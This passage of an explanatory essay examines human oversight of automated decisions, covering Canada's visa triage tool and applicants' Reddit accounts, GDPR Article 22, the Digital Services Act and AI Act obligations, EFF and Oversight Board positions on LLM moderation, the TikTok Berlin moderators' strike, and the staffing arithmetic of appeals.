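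The study is more useful as a warning about archives. In about a third of the decisions to publish, users said the comment was toxic but not bad enough to remove. Professional moderators answer to a company and its policies, so a model that copies them perfectly may still enforce a stricter standard than the community wants. Barnoy cautions against treating agreement with users as proof of legitimacy, because a majority can be wrong about what a minority should have to endure.

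### Waiting for a visa

Canada's immigration department has done much of what critics of automation ask for. It publishes impact assessments, commissions outside review and leaves refusals to officers. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's assessment of the tool for overseas visitor visas with what applicants wrote on Reddit, and found three asymmetries between the official account and applicants' experience.

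The first is epistemic, meaning that it concerns who knows what. The National Research Council, which reviewed the tool, suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept decision trees because people can understand them. Yet applicants can't see the rules. Das and colleagues quote a post about a traveller who was refused a transit visa for lack of funds, despite reporting 1,500 Canadian dollars for a layover of about four hours. "Is this not enough?" its writer asked. Others compared bank balances to try to work out a threshold. Danaher's concern about opacity doesn't quite fit here, because the rules are simple enough to explain and the department has chosen to keep them secret. Secrecy may prevent some fraud, but Das and colleagues point out that guesswork can encourage applicants to misrepresent themselves, which gives officers more to check.

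The second asymmetry is jurisdictional. The department describes a single system that treats applications consistently, but applicants suspect that their nationality, visa office or existing American visa affects their chances. Das and colleagues note that the assessment contains little about how nationality or wealth might affect decisions.

The third, which they call temporal-relational, concerns waiting and its effects on other people. The department rates the tool's impact as moderate overall and its effect on rights and freedoms as little or none. One applicant was pregnant and wanted her parents there for the birth in November, so a visa in January would have been almost the same as a refusal. The tool speeds up routine files most, so people with complicated cases gain least.

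These findings describe the visa process as a whole better than they describe the tool. The researchers collected about 3,200 Reddit posts, and only about 5% belonged to the groups they analysed closely. People who have been refused or kept waiting are probably more likely to post. An officer can also write a vague refusal without any software, and nobody who posted could tell whether the tool had affected their case, although being unable to tell is part of the complaint.

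The lawyer Yameena Ansari makes much the same point in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. She says that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the tool classified them, and that the records they can request don't clearly state whether it played a part. The department replied that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. Those remedies address the officer's refusal, so they don't help someone who was eventually approved after an unnecessary full review.

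### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

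Having someone click "approve" may not be enough to show that a decision wasn't based "solely" on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. The share of suggestions that officers follow could therefore matter legally as well as statistically. Removing one post about a compost heap probably isn't significant enough for Article 22, but closing an account that someone relies on for a living might be.

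Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform can remove a post automatically, but it has to give the user reasons and disclose the automation. If the user complains, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Small companies are exempt from this complaints system, so the gardening forum probably would be too. For large platforms, a trained person who reads every complaint clearly provides supervision, but it is arguable whether someone who watches a model decide a thousand complaints does.

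The EU's AI Act will add duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including examining training data for bias and enabling human overseers to recognise automation bias, much as Citron proposed in 2008. The high-risk list covers tools that help authorities examine visa and asylum applications, and tools that help judges or arbitrators apply the law. It doesn't cover ordinary content moderation. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment called the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The AI Omnibus didn't amend Article 22 of the GDPR, to which the European Commission proposed separate changes in November 2025.

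Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases its safeguards on a system's impact level, from 1 to 4, which federal departments determine by answering a questionnaire. The visitor visa tool is at level 2, which, as Das and colleagues explain, requires measures such as peer review, bias testing, human override and a way for people to seek recourse. At levels 3 and 4, a person has to make the final decision. Although level 2 doesn't require this, the department that runs the visa tool has chosen to leave refusals to officers. Another department with a level 2 system could automate them, so it matters which harms the questionnaire covers. Das and colleagues argue that it takes too little account of the harm caused by waiting.

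### Appeals on social media

Campaigners want more than the Digital Services Act requires. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) sets out eight recommendations from the digital rights group EFF. EFF wants automation to help human moderators without replacing them, and wants people to decide appeals promptly after users have had a chance to supply context. Such appeals would restore both a hearing and an independent judge. EFF also calls for regular audits for bias, especially for conflict zones and languages with little training data, and asks lawmakers not to force platforms to automate.

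In October the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, opened an inquiry into moderation by large language models. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) invites comments on appeals, when cases should go to a person, and how to audit these systems. The Board sees possible benefits, including better explanations and fewer wrongful removals, and plans to publish guidance for the whole industry.

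The Board has had early access to Meta's new system, so it may be able to check claims that outsiders can't, such as Meta's figure of 13% fewer mistakes. But that access is confidential, so users will have to trust the Board's conclusions unless Meta releases enough data for others to test them. The Board has called for data transparency.

### The people whose judgement was copied

Years after a reviewer removes a post, a company may use that decision to train a system that judges posts the reviewer never saw. The company seldom has to ask permission, since employers usually own the records their staff produce.

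In July 2025, moderators at TikTok's office in Berlin went on strike. TikTok planned to close their department of about 150 people and give the work to AI and outside contractors. The strikers said they had helped to train the machines that would replace them, and their union, ver.di, demanded severance pay and longer notice periods.

The dispute involved more than one possible wrong. A company might owe its moderators money for a second use of their work, job security, or a warning that their decisions would train a model. Higher pay wouldn't settle whether they had agreed to that use. Reviewers also don't all want the same thing. EFF acknowledges that automation can spare poorly paid moderators from seeing horrific material, and a moderator could welcome that relief but still object to losing their job. The volunteers whose removal decisions trained Crossmod were unpaid, but they might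 reasonably have wanted a say in which communities used it.

Consent also affects how good the copied judgements are. The moderator who removed the compost post while only sixty percent sure might have chosen differently, or at least recorded the doubt, if told that the decision would help determine whether thousands of later jokes were removed. An organisation that tells reviewers about this use in advance can ask them to mark uncertain cases and decisions that depended on something outside the file. It could also let them withdraw a decision from training if they change their minds. The original outcome would still stand, just as a court ruling can still bind the parties after later courts stop following it.

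Replacing reviewers also makes appeals harder to provide. Suppose a platform removes a million posts a week and users appeal 3% of them. At five minutes each, the 30,000 appeals take 2,500 hours, or about 70 people working 36 hours a week. If the platform keeps only 20 reviewers, they can decide 8,640 appeals a week at that pace, and the backlog grows by more than 21,000. To keep up, they would have to decide each appeal in about 86 seconds, including reading any context the user has added.

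The company could have the model draft a decision on each appeal for a reviewer to approve. This would save time but make the appeal less independent of the original decision. A better way to save time is to send uncertain posts to a person before the model acts, which reduces wrongful removals and therefore appeals.

Twenty reviewers who see only appeals will also become less familiar with ordinary posts. They may come to think most users are angry or most removals are doubtful, and they will have few chances to notice that "slug" has become an insult. Once they leave, nobody on staff will have learned the job by doing it. The platform could avoid this by giving every reviewer a weekly share of the audit sample, which it needs anyway. New reviewers could learn by deciding the same posts as experienced colleagues and comparing answers.
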